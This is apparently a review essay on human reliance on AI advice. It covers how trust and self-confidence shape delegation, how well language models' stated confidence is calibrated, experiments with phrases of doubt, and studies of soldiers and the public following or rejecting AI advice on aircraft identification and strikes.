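This need not contradict Chong and colleagues. If the two ratings have equal weight, whichever varies more will appear to be the stronger influence. Suppose everyone in an experiment rates their self-confidence between 60 and 65, while their ratings of trust in the AI range from 30 to 90. Trust will then explain almost all the differences in how much people use the AI, even if a one-point change in self-confidence has just as much effect as a one-point change in trust. Biswas and colleagues varied their AI's accuracy from task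 to task, which probably made trust in it vary a good deal. To compare the two influences fairly, researchers would need to report how much a one-point change in each rating affects use of the AI.

Biswas and colleagues also found that participants updated their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a user starts out believing that the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it answer ten questions. She then sees it answer nine out of ten new questions correctly. By Bayes' rule her estimate should rise to 75%, but with half the update it rises only to 67.5%. If she thinks she is right 70% of the time herself, she will keep doing the task when she should hand it over to the AI.

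Participants also carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their belief was at the end of one task, it was three or four points higher at the start of the next. Someone impressed by the AI's grammar would therefore expect somewhat better travel plans from it, although skill at grammar is poor evidence of skill at planning travel.

Task difficulty might also matter, since a hard task should lower people's confidence in themselves. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) tested this in three experiments. In the first, which simulated warehouse management, people used the automation more when they had more trust in it and less confidence in themselves. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In the second, participants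 looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels.

In Patton's third experiment, both perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence affected people's use of the automation. So that difference doesn't seem to account for the effect of workload. An operator with too much else to do may hand over a task even if she believes she does it better than the machine.

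### Confidence before and after advice

Results can also depend on when researchers ask about confidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in front of them. On each occasion, they did half of the images under time pressure.

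As the rule predicts, experts who had been more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, and so did those with more professional experience. But higher confidence during the AI-assisted session was associated with more reliance.

The two results are compatible because the second kind of confidence depends partly on the AI. An expert who sees that the AI's figure is close to her own has a reason to feel surer, and one who adopts the AI's figure may feel sure because she trusts it. She is then rating her confidence in an answer that she and the AI produced together. If researchers subtracted that rating from her trust in the AI, some of the same trust would be included in both numbers. To test the rule, they need to ask about self-confidence before the user sees any advice.

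The experts estimated more accurately overall with the AI's help. In about 7% of cases, however, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's figure, which Rosbach and colleagues count as automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. They interpret this as anchoring, an undue pull towards a number one has been shown. That label seems too harsh for the average case because, as they acknowledge, giving independent advice about half the weight is generally sensible. The 7% is better evidence of a problem, since the experts' first estimates in those cases were correct.

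### What causes people to hand over a task?

Most of these studies found that people use automation more when they trust it more, and several found that self-confidence reduces use. The evidence about cause is less conclusive. Lee and Moray controlled the faults in their plant, so their experiments can show that failures cause people to change how they work. But they measured trust and self-confidence without controlling them. The 1994 model also relates the use of automation in a trial to ratings from the same trial, and operators may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done. Patton notes that Thomas Sheridan similarly suggested in 1989 that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to.

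Biswas and colleagues reduce this problem by using beliefs that participants formed before deciding whether to delegate. A third factor could still affect both the beliefs and the decision. For example, people who generally like technology may think well of the AI and also enjoy using it. In the pathology experiment, experts followed the AI more when they were short of time. This effect is probably causal, because the researchers varied the time pressure. They did not vary confidence, and the experts always worked with the AI second, after they had seen the task once.

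A study by He and colleagues came closest to changing self-confidence directly. Some participants received a tutorial intended to correct their view of their own ability. Among people who had overrated themselves, it improved both their self-assessment and their use of the AI's advice. But the tutorial also revealed that the AI could be wrong, which may have changed their trust in it, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of self-confidence. The tutorial also risked making matters worse for people who had underrated themselves and already saw too little reason to reject bad advice.

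## What happens when the machine says how sure it is?

A user who knows that a machine is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about the case in front of her. Many AI systems offer some help by indicating their confidence in each answer with a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", or just a confident tone. This information applies to a single answer, unlike a report that engineers have tested the system thoroughly.

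A stated percentage is calibrated if it matches how often the answers that carry it are right. Of 100 answers marked "90% sure", 90 should be right. If only 70 are, a user who follows every one makes 30 errors where she expected 10. To measure the mismatch, researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar stated confidence and work out the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

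Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total, and accuracy and confidence are the group's averages. Suppose 60 answers marked 90% confident are right 80% of the time, and 40 answers marked 60% confident are right 60% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

A calibrated confidence figure can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. If a system is right 70% of the time and marks every answer "70% sure", its calibration error is zero, but the user can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. To be useful, the figure also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

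### How well do models' statements match their results?

Language models tend to overstate their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap widened on harder questions because stated confidence fell less than accuracy did, a pattern people also show. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported about 94% confidence however good or bad their explanations were.

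A model may have better information about whether its answer is right than its wording conveys. As it writes, it assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and researchers can read these. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of 301 participants, who saw only the text of answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with an AUC of about 0.6.

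Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of confidence. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for confidence statements alone, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect.

One suggested cause of models' overconfidence is that developers often train them on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed, assured ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that ten components inside a model raised its stated confidence whether or not its answer was correct. Changing just those ten made the model's stated confidence match its accuracy much more closely.

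Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that a model that has committed to an answer then produces text that supports it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own than as the user's. To get a fairer estimate, it suggests presenting the answer to the model as if the user had written it.

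Internal probabilities are not always the better guide. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI must identify and place it. GPT-4.1's internal probabilities implied 97% confidence in its placements, but only 53% were right. When the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its average confidence in the piece it had placed was 55%, close to its accuracy, but the AUC was only 0.65.

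The researchers replayed the same puzzle with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Like GPT-4.1, both models reported more uncertainty when the instructions were vague. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% but reported uncertainty hardly changed, because the models often chose a look-alike almost as confidently as the right piece. The models could also express doubt by asking for clarification, but GPT-5 did so on only about 17% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%.

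### Doubt placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran what is now the standard experiment on phrases of doubt. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw AI answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose four right answers and four wrong ones. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The third group's answers had no phrases of doubt, and the fourth group had no AI.

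When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants' agreement with it fell from 81% to 75% and their accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Doubt expressed impersonally had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Participants without the AI got 74% right, so the AI's answers lowered accuracy by about 10 points when they came without doubt, and first-person doubt removed most of that loss.

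This gain is surprising because the researchers had added the expressions of doubt at random. An answer that began with "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other, so the phrase could not have helped people pick out the errors. But it did make them more careful, and they reported searching the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

Whether that extra care helps depends on how often the AI is right. Within the first-person group, a phrase of doubt lowered participants' accuracy by about four percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about eight when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, expressing doubt at random would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy on the doubted answers by nearly three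 points. This is a rough estimate from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to a better AI, but it is a reason not to apply the 2023 result directly to more accurate systems.

The phrases also seem to have affected how people treated answers that did not contain them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, 44% of the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with 33% of the group that never saw any doubt. The impersonal phrases had no such effect. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future, so it probably lowered their opinion of the system as a whole.

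### What makes a warning useful?

A stated confidence can improve decisions if it separates right answers from wrong ones and the user has another way to reach the answer. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It marks 60 answers "90% sure", of which 54 are right, and the other 40 "40% sure", of which 16 are right. A user who would get 60% of the second group right on her own can follow the machine on the first group, answer the second herself, and get 54 + 24 = 78 right. If she would get only 35% of the second group right, her total is 54 + 14 = 68, which is worse than following the machine throughout. The 40% rating is accurate in both cases, but it helps her only if she can get more than 40% of those answers right herself.

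Steyvers and colleagues varied whether a model's explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then looked only at the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people judged the AI's accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

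In the puzzle study, the person giving instructions did have independent knowledge, because she knew which piece she wanted. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each one. The groups differed in what they saw:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
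| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt added when the model's reported uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The third and fourth groups saw the same expressions of doubt attached to different moves. For the third group, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to place the doubt, and people rejected many more wrong moves while still accepting most of the right ones. For the fourth, the doubt followed the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors no better than chance on these moves. Compared with people who saw only the description, this group's acceptance rate was 7 points lower for wrong moves and 19 points lower for right ones, so the doubt mainly made people use the model's suggestions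 less.

No deployed system can place doubt as the researchers did for the third group, because it would have to identify which of its answers were wrong. The precise description is more practical, since it gave people something to compare with their own instruction and cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points with almost no downside. The participants were judging recordings, though, so the study does not show whether they could have corrected the AI's mistakes.

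More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted Kim's medical task for 192 people. Some saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some a shade of red over each uncertain word. GPT-4o mini produced both the answers and the scores. None of these displays improved people's accuracy, which was 62% to 65% with the scores and 66% without them.

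The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no clear sign that the increase was limited to right answers. People who saw scores for each step clicked on the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and also searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The study tested scores rather than first-person phrases, so it is not a failed replication of Kim's result. But it suggests that displaying uncertainty can discourage the checking that makes the display useful.

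### Do users ignore or misread the figures?

People, including experts, often misinterpret probabilities. If users ignore or misunderstand the machine's stated confidence, better calibration would make little difference.

People take a machine's stated confidence into account when deciding whether to follow its advice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants adopted its advice at rates of 40%, 57% and 70% respectively. Their accuracy rose by 12 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and by only about 7 in the other two groups.

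Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that its confidence figures were wrong. In effect, participants read the percentages correctly but trusted them too much.

Words have a similar influence but are less precise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", a larger difference than most writers would expect. People can also misunderstand why a system expresses doubt. Some of Kim's participants thought the AI was trying to avoid liability or to seem more human.

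Defenders reply that training and better wording can solve these problems, but one form of training that Li and colleagues tested with another 126 people did not improve their overall performance. The researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, showed them after each practice question whether they and the AI had been right, and summarised the AI's performance at the end. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. If they knew the AI overstated its accuracy by ten points, they could in principle have subtracted ten from each figure. Instead, participants lost trust in the AI's predictions as well and rejected more of its good advice.

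The case for better wording is somewhat stronger, since doubt expressed in the first person worked better than impersonal doubt, and precise descriptions helped people catch errors. But wording can only convey the information the system has about its own mistakes. If that information is poor, more persuasive wording will make people reject good answers along with bad ones. Improving the information therefore seems more urgent than teaching users to interpret it.

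### When the machine's confidence rubs off

A machine's stated confidence may also change how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence each time. For each prediction with the AI, they gave their own answer and rating before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated about 80% confidence on average, while the participants were right 64% of the time.

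In the middle stage, participants' self-confidence moved closer to the AI's average confidence, and it stayed closer after the AI was removed. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not simply raise everyone's confidence. The shift occurred even among people who only watched the AI make decisions. It was weaker when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

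The drift was harmful for most of them. About three-quarters were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first stage, but that relationship disappeared in the later stages.

This complicates the rule that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves. Suppose a user puts the AI's accuracy at 80% and her own at 70%. If working with it raises her self-confidence to 76%, the difference shrinks from 10 points to 4 and she becomes less likely to take its advice, although neither has become better at the task. Consistent with this, when the AI acted as an adviser, people with poorer calibration rejected more of its correct advice and made less accurate final decisions. These are correlations, so the change in self-confidence may not have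 caused the errors.

The drift is not fully established either. Every participant worked with or watched the same AI, and no group made all 120 predictions alone, so practice may have caused some of the change. Accuracy did not improve over the three stages, but people can grow more confident with practice without becoming more accurate. A stronger test would be to give some people an AI that stated 60% confidence and others one that stated 90%, and see whether their self-confidence moved in different directions.

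If the effect is real, it matters most for systems that use the answer of the person or the machine, whichever is more confident. Li and colleagues tried this arrangement with a third of their participants. When only one of the two was right, the system chose the wrong answer more often for participants who were more poorly calibrated.

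## What have later experiments with soldiers and the public shown?

The drone survey asked American troops which aircraft they would choose in an imagined battle. Since then, researchers have mostly studied AI decision aids, and some have recorded whether people act on the advice. The results seem to conflict, partly because of what the researchers counted, though some of the conflict is real. Members of the public often changed their minds to agree with an AI, while West Point cadets did so about half as often. Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when an AI recommended them than when human intelligence officers did.

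### A second opinion on an aircraft

In the largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults an aircraft identification task in 2022. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten more. They had ten or seven seconds to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by comparing a picture with a guide to three features of the wings and tail. The features were partly hidden in the five easier rounds, while in the harder rounds one could be hidden completely, which made any advice participants received impossible to check.

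In most rounds, the participant then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers chose at random whether this advice was right, so an adviser with "extensive testing and training" was wrong about as often as one still in training.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how persuasive the advice was, because participants had no reason to change an answer the adviser agreed with. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the adviser and the participant would disagree in about half of the rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If participants switched only when they disagreed with the adviser, they switched in about 46% of the disagreements.

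Horowitz and Kahn tested four hypotheses:

1. People who know nothing about AI avoid its advice, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.
2. People who trust AI in general are more likely to follow its advice.
3. People are more likely to follow an adviser, human or AI, that has had more testing and training.
4. People who are more confident in their own ability are less likely to follow advice.

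They report support for all four, but some effects are small and some are less certain than others. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the analyst. The experiment included about 40,000 rounds with each kind of adviser, so even effects this small were statistically significant.

A human analyst changed more minds than an AI when both were described as well tested, but fewer when both were described as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished AI to make fewer mistakes than a human trainee.

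General trust in AI seems to have affected how much the testing mattered. People with above-average trust switched substantially more often for the well-tested AI, while testing made little difference to how often people with below-average trust switched. If this is right, test results will do little to persuade people who distrust AI as a whole. But the regression results are harder to reconcile with the second hypothesis. After controlling for knowledge of AI and other factors, the AI sentiment variable was associated with less switching. Either high scores on this variable mean dislike of AI, or the apparent effect of trust depends on which other variables the regression includes.

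The self-confidence results fit the rule that people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than themselves. Participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with over 25% of those who got none right. But good and bad performers followed the well-tested analyst equally often. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. It is sensible for someone who can hardly do the task to follow an extensively tested adviser, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

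### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn based their first hypothesis on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They asked participants how familiar they were with AI, tested their knowledge with two quiz questions, and asked about their experience of programming and of products that use AI. They then combined the answers into an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice rose and then fell on all four measures:

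| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall at the end is the least certain part of the curve. For the combined index, the equation behind it is

log-odds of switching = c + 1.289b − 1.547b²

where b is a person's score and c covers everything else. The peak is at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. On this equation, then, more background in AI went with more reliance for most of the sample. The 16% in the table appears to be the prediction for a perfect score of 1, although nobody scored above about 0.9. For the top scorers, the equation predicts about 19%, close to the figure for people with no background at all.

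The curve from an equation of this form must also fall as steeply as it rises, so it would show a fall even if reliance actually levelled off. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the average score of about 0.22, then decline and level out. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that reliance rises with a little knowledge, but they do not establish where it stops rising or how far it falls.

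The curve also shows how often people switched, not whether they were right to, so we can't conclude from it that a rate of 25% is over-reliance or that 16% is appropriate. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence on this from participants who did badly during practice. They looked at the switches that either corrected a mistake or spoiled a right answer. Among participants with the least AI background, about half of these switches were corrections, roughly what they would get by switching at random. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at telling its good advice from its bad, which matters more than whether they take less of it.

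### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made no significant difference to either group. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested, but only 4.6% when it was still in training. The matched public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as those above, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the difference between the groups is more reliable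 than either group's exact rate.

Both following and rejecting a machine's advice can be fatal in this kind of task. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because an automated system misidentified aircraft and the crews usually deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues give the opposite example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

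To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds with advice from an AI, where a careful participant could tell when the advice was wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. The paper also gives rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The adjusted rates are higher mainly because they are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, while the first pair also counts rounds where the advice was right. Doubling 3.9% and 9.0% gives 7.8% and 18.0%, close to the adjusted rates.

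The figures for algorithm aversion are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They also conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

They say they used only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice. If the totals include all of those rounds, the count of "rejected" advice probably includes people who agreed with it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then be counted as averse to algorithms.

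This could make a large difference. Suppose half of the advice was right and both groups did as well in these rounds as in practice, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. Cadets would have received correct advice in 258 rounds and already agreed with it in about 199, leaving 59 chances to correct a mistake. Only about 30 of the 229 cases counted as aversion would then be real rejections. The same calculation gives the public about 304 rejections out of 382 chances.

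On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the useful corrections and the public about 80%, even though the published rates are nearly equal. The true figures are surely different, because the practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit. But the published figures do not establish that the two groups were equally averse to AI advice. A recount using only the disagreements would determine whether they were.

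### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think that military training, including training with AI, may explain why cadets followed bad advice less often than the public, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in several other ways. Most obviously, they were much better at identifying aircraft, so they may have rejected bad advice simply because they could see it was wrong, whatever their attitude to AI.

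The cadets also knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the index of AI background against 0.25 for the matched public. Of the cadets, 14% answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with about 0.3% of the original 9,000. Kahn and colleagues infer that the cadets were further along the curve, towards the end where reliance is appropriate. That inference depends on which version of the curve is used. In the equation from the earlier study, a score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak, where people are predicted to rely on AI most. The two papers weight the parts of the index differently, so the comparison is rough, but it does not clearly support the explanation.

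In a regression on 870 rounds with wrong AI advice, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow the advice, but being a West Point cadet was associated with about 60% lower odds of following it. This suggests that skill and knowledge aren't the whole explanation. But it doesn't rule out the curve, because the regression tested for a steady rise or fall, and a rise among beginners could cancel out a fall among experts.

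The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person had probably not learned much about AI in the meantime. The task was no easier in 2025, but attitudes to advice from an AI may have changed, because by then many students had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The cadets were also all American, whereas the public came from nine countries. Surveying students at civilian American universities in the same year as the cadets would have removed both differences.

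The cadets' general trust in AI does not explain the result either, since they averaged 0.61 on the trust index and the public averaged 0.59. But the two groups held different opinions about AI. Cadets were more likely to find it exciting and less likely to find it sinister, though they were also more worried that it was dangerous. Among the public, agreement that AI is generally more accurate than humans exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement was ahead by seven points. That belief is probably the most relevant to whether someone defers to an AI's answer, and it is only one of the seven that the index averages.

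The cadets' results also weaken an assumption behind the earlier study. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason for ordinary adults to do this task differently from the relatively junior personnel who would do it in practice. If cadets follow bad advice less than half as often as ordinary adults, surveys of the public may overestimate how much automation bias to expect from soldiers.

### What senior officers say they trust

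Lushenko studied more experienced officers, but asked them for ratings rather than decisions. In October 2023, a small sample of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each rated nine descriptions of AI-enabled technologies in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine features in the descriptions, including the technology's precision, purpose and degree of autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it.

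Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, any systematic difference between the ratings of more and less precise systems must come from precision. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), so 0.5 is neutral.

Officers gave the most precise systems an average trust rating of 0.70 and the least precise 0.59, a difference of a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, by 0.07. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, while those that shared control with a person averaged 0.68. Officers also rated systems operated entirely by hand lower than those with shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. They objected most strongly to full autonomy when the system was meant to carry out strikes.

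According to Lushenko, studies including Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) have found that citizens and security analysts also prefer non-lethal uses of AI. Zwald and colleagues too found that the effect of autonomy depends on what the system is for. They concluded that trust in machines varies with context. This fits Lushenko's results, in which the same degree of autonomy reduced trust more when a system was choosing whom to attack.

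Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Moving from the fewest deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, almost three times the effect of precision, and brought the average down to 0.47. This may not be a loss of trust in Lushenko's sense, which concerns whether a technology will perform as expected. An officer might expect a system to hit its target but still give it a low rating because she thinks the civilian deaths are wrong. One respondent wrote that civilian deaths were acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which sounds more like a moral judgment about the strike than a prediction about the machine.

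International oversight increased officers' trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American oversight had nearly the same effect. The descriptions stated the system's precision separately, so officers were not just inferring that regulated systems are more accurate. They may have valued having someone to hold responsible, or expected oversight to prevent uses they would oppose.

It made no significant difference whether the AI was part of a ground, air or space system, or whether America's allies or adversaries had adopted it too. The first result does not contradict the drone survey, in which respondents chose between aircraft with and without a pilot on board. Lushenko presents his findings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but they are better evidence about AI on the battlefield, because the technologies he described were for strikes,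 protection and intelligence during a war.

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to a real decision to use force by testing a detailed replica of an AI decision aid used in military targeting, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more likely to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human analysts than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information.

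*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the study's abstract, which describes this as strong evidence of algorithmic aversion. A commenter there adds that the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each target, and that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful approved more strikes.

The gap was algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the AI was at least as accurate as the human intelligence officers, because otherwise preferring the officers was not a mistake. Someone who knew nothing about the accuracy of either could reasonably be more cautious about the AI because it is newer.

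The absence of automation bias should also be interpreted carefully, because participants may have deferred too much to both the AI and the human analysts, even though they did not defer more to the AI. An experiment can show whether participants check the AI's work only if some of its recommendations contain errors they could detect. The aircraft experiments included such errors, and even the cadets missed some.

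The wider gap at high collateral damage resembles the drone survey's finding that the preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when a strike could hit friendly troops. The same two explanations are possible. Participants may have thought the AI slightly less accurate, or they may have felt that a machine should not take part in such decisions, however accurate it is.

The effect of extra detail favours the first explanation. If people objected to a machine's involvement as such, seeing its sources should not have removed their objection. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned participants in a single experiment to see more or less detail, since the participants in two separate experiments may differ in other ways. It also doesn't show whether the detail helped people judge the recommendations or merely reassured them. To find out, researchers could add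 equally detailed information to some bad recommendations and see whether approval of those also rose.

Caution about each recommendation does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The AI would produce 18,250 in a year, so even if officers approved its targets only half as often, they would approve about 90 times as many. He fears that such systems could greatly increase lawful destruction even if no one defers to them improperly.

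The behaviour of individual officers does not always determine how an army uses AI. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much certainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, testing operators for automation bias would miss the most important decision, which commanders made.

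### Why the results differ

Two of these studies had participants answer the question themselves before they received advice, and two did not.

| Study | Participants | Task | AI compared with a human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft, then keep or change the answer | Less persuasive if well tested, more persuasive if still in training |
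| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | The same | No significant difference |
| Lushenko | Senior American officers | Rate trust in a described technology | No human adviser |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject a strike | Less persuasive, until participants saw more detail |

In the aircraft task, a participant who ignored the AI was usually keeping her own earlier answer. She might have ignored a human analyst too, and the cadets ignored both about equally often. The Israeli participants had no earlier answer to keep, so their choices show more about which adviser they preferred. The same person could easily ignore all advisers when she has seen the aircraft herself and prefer a human adviser when she has to depend on someone.

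An AI may even be irrelevant when people can see the situation for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes experiments in which information from an AI had no detectable effect, good or bad, on people's decisions. The researchers attribute this to participants being confident enough in their own senses to do without it. An officer who approves a strike on a distant building can't rely on her own senses, because everything she knows about the target comes from other people or machines.

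The stakes also differed. Participants in the aircraft task only had to classify a picture, whereas the Israeli experiments and Lushenko's descriptions specified how much harm civilians would suffer. In both, greater harm made people warier of AI. This might explain why the public showed no general aversion to AI in the aircraft task, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could repeat the aircraft task and tell some participants that a hostile aircraft will be shot down and that airliners use the same route. If the stakes are responsible, those participants should be less willing to follow the AI than to follow the human analyst.

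Lushenko's officers could also rate a system lower because it was badly regulated or killed too many civilians, without giving anything up. Someone deciding whether to use the system would have to weigh those objections against what she would lose without it. The officers' average rating of 0.59 for fully autonomous systems leans slightly toward trust, but it doesn't show how many of them would let such a system fire.

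Differences between the samples may explain some of the remaining differences. Cadets have had military training but have not yet begun their careers, while the war college officers had decades of service. The Israeli personnel belonged to an army whose use of AI in Gaza was already publicly controversial. Some may have had direct experience with such systems, and others may have wanted to appear careful in front of researchers. No two of these studies gave the same task to different military groups, so it is impossible to say how much experience or nationality matters.

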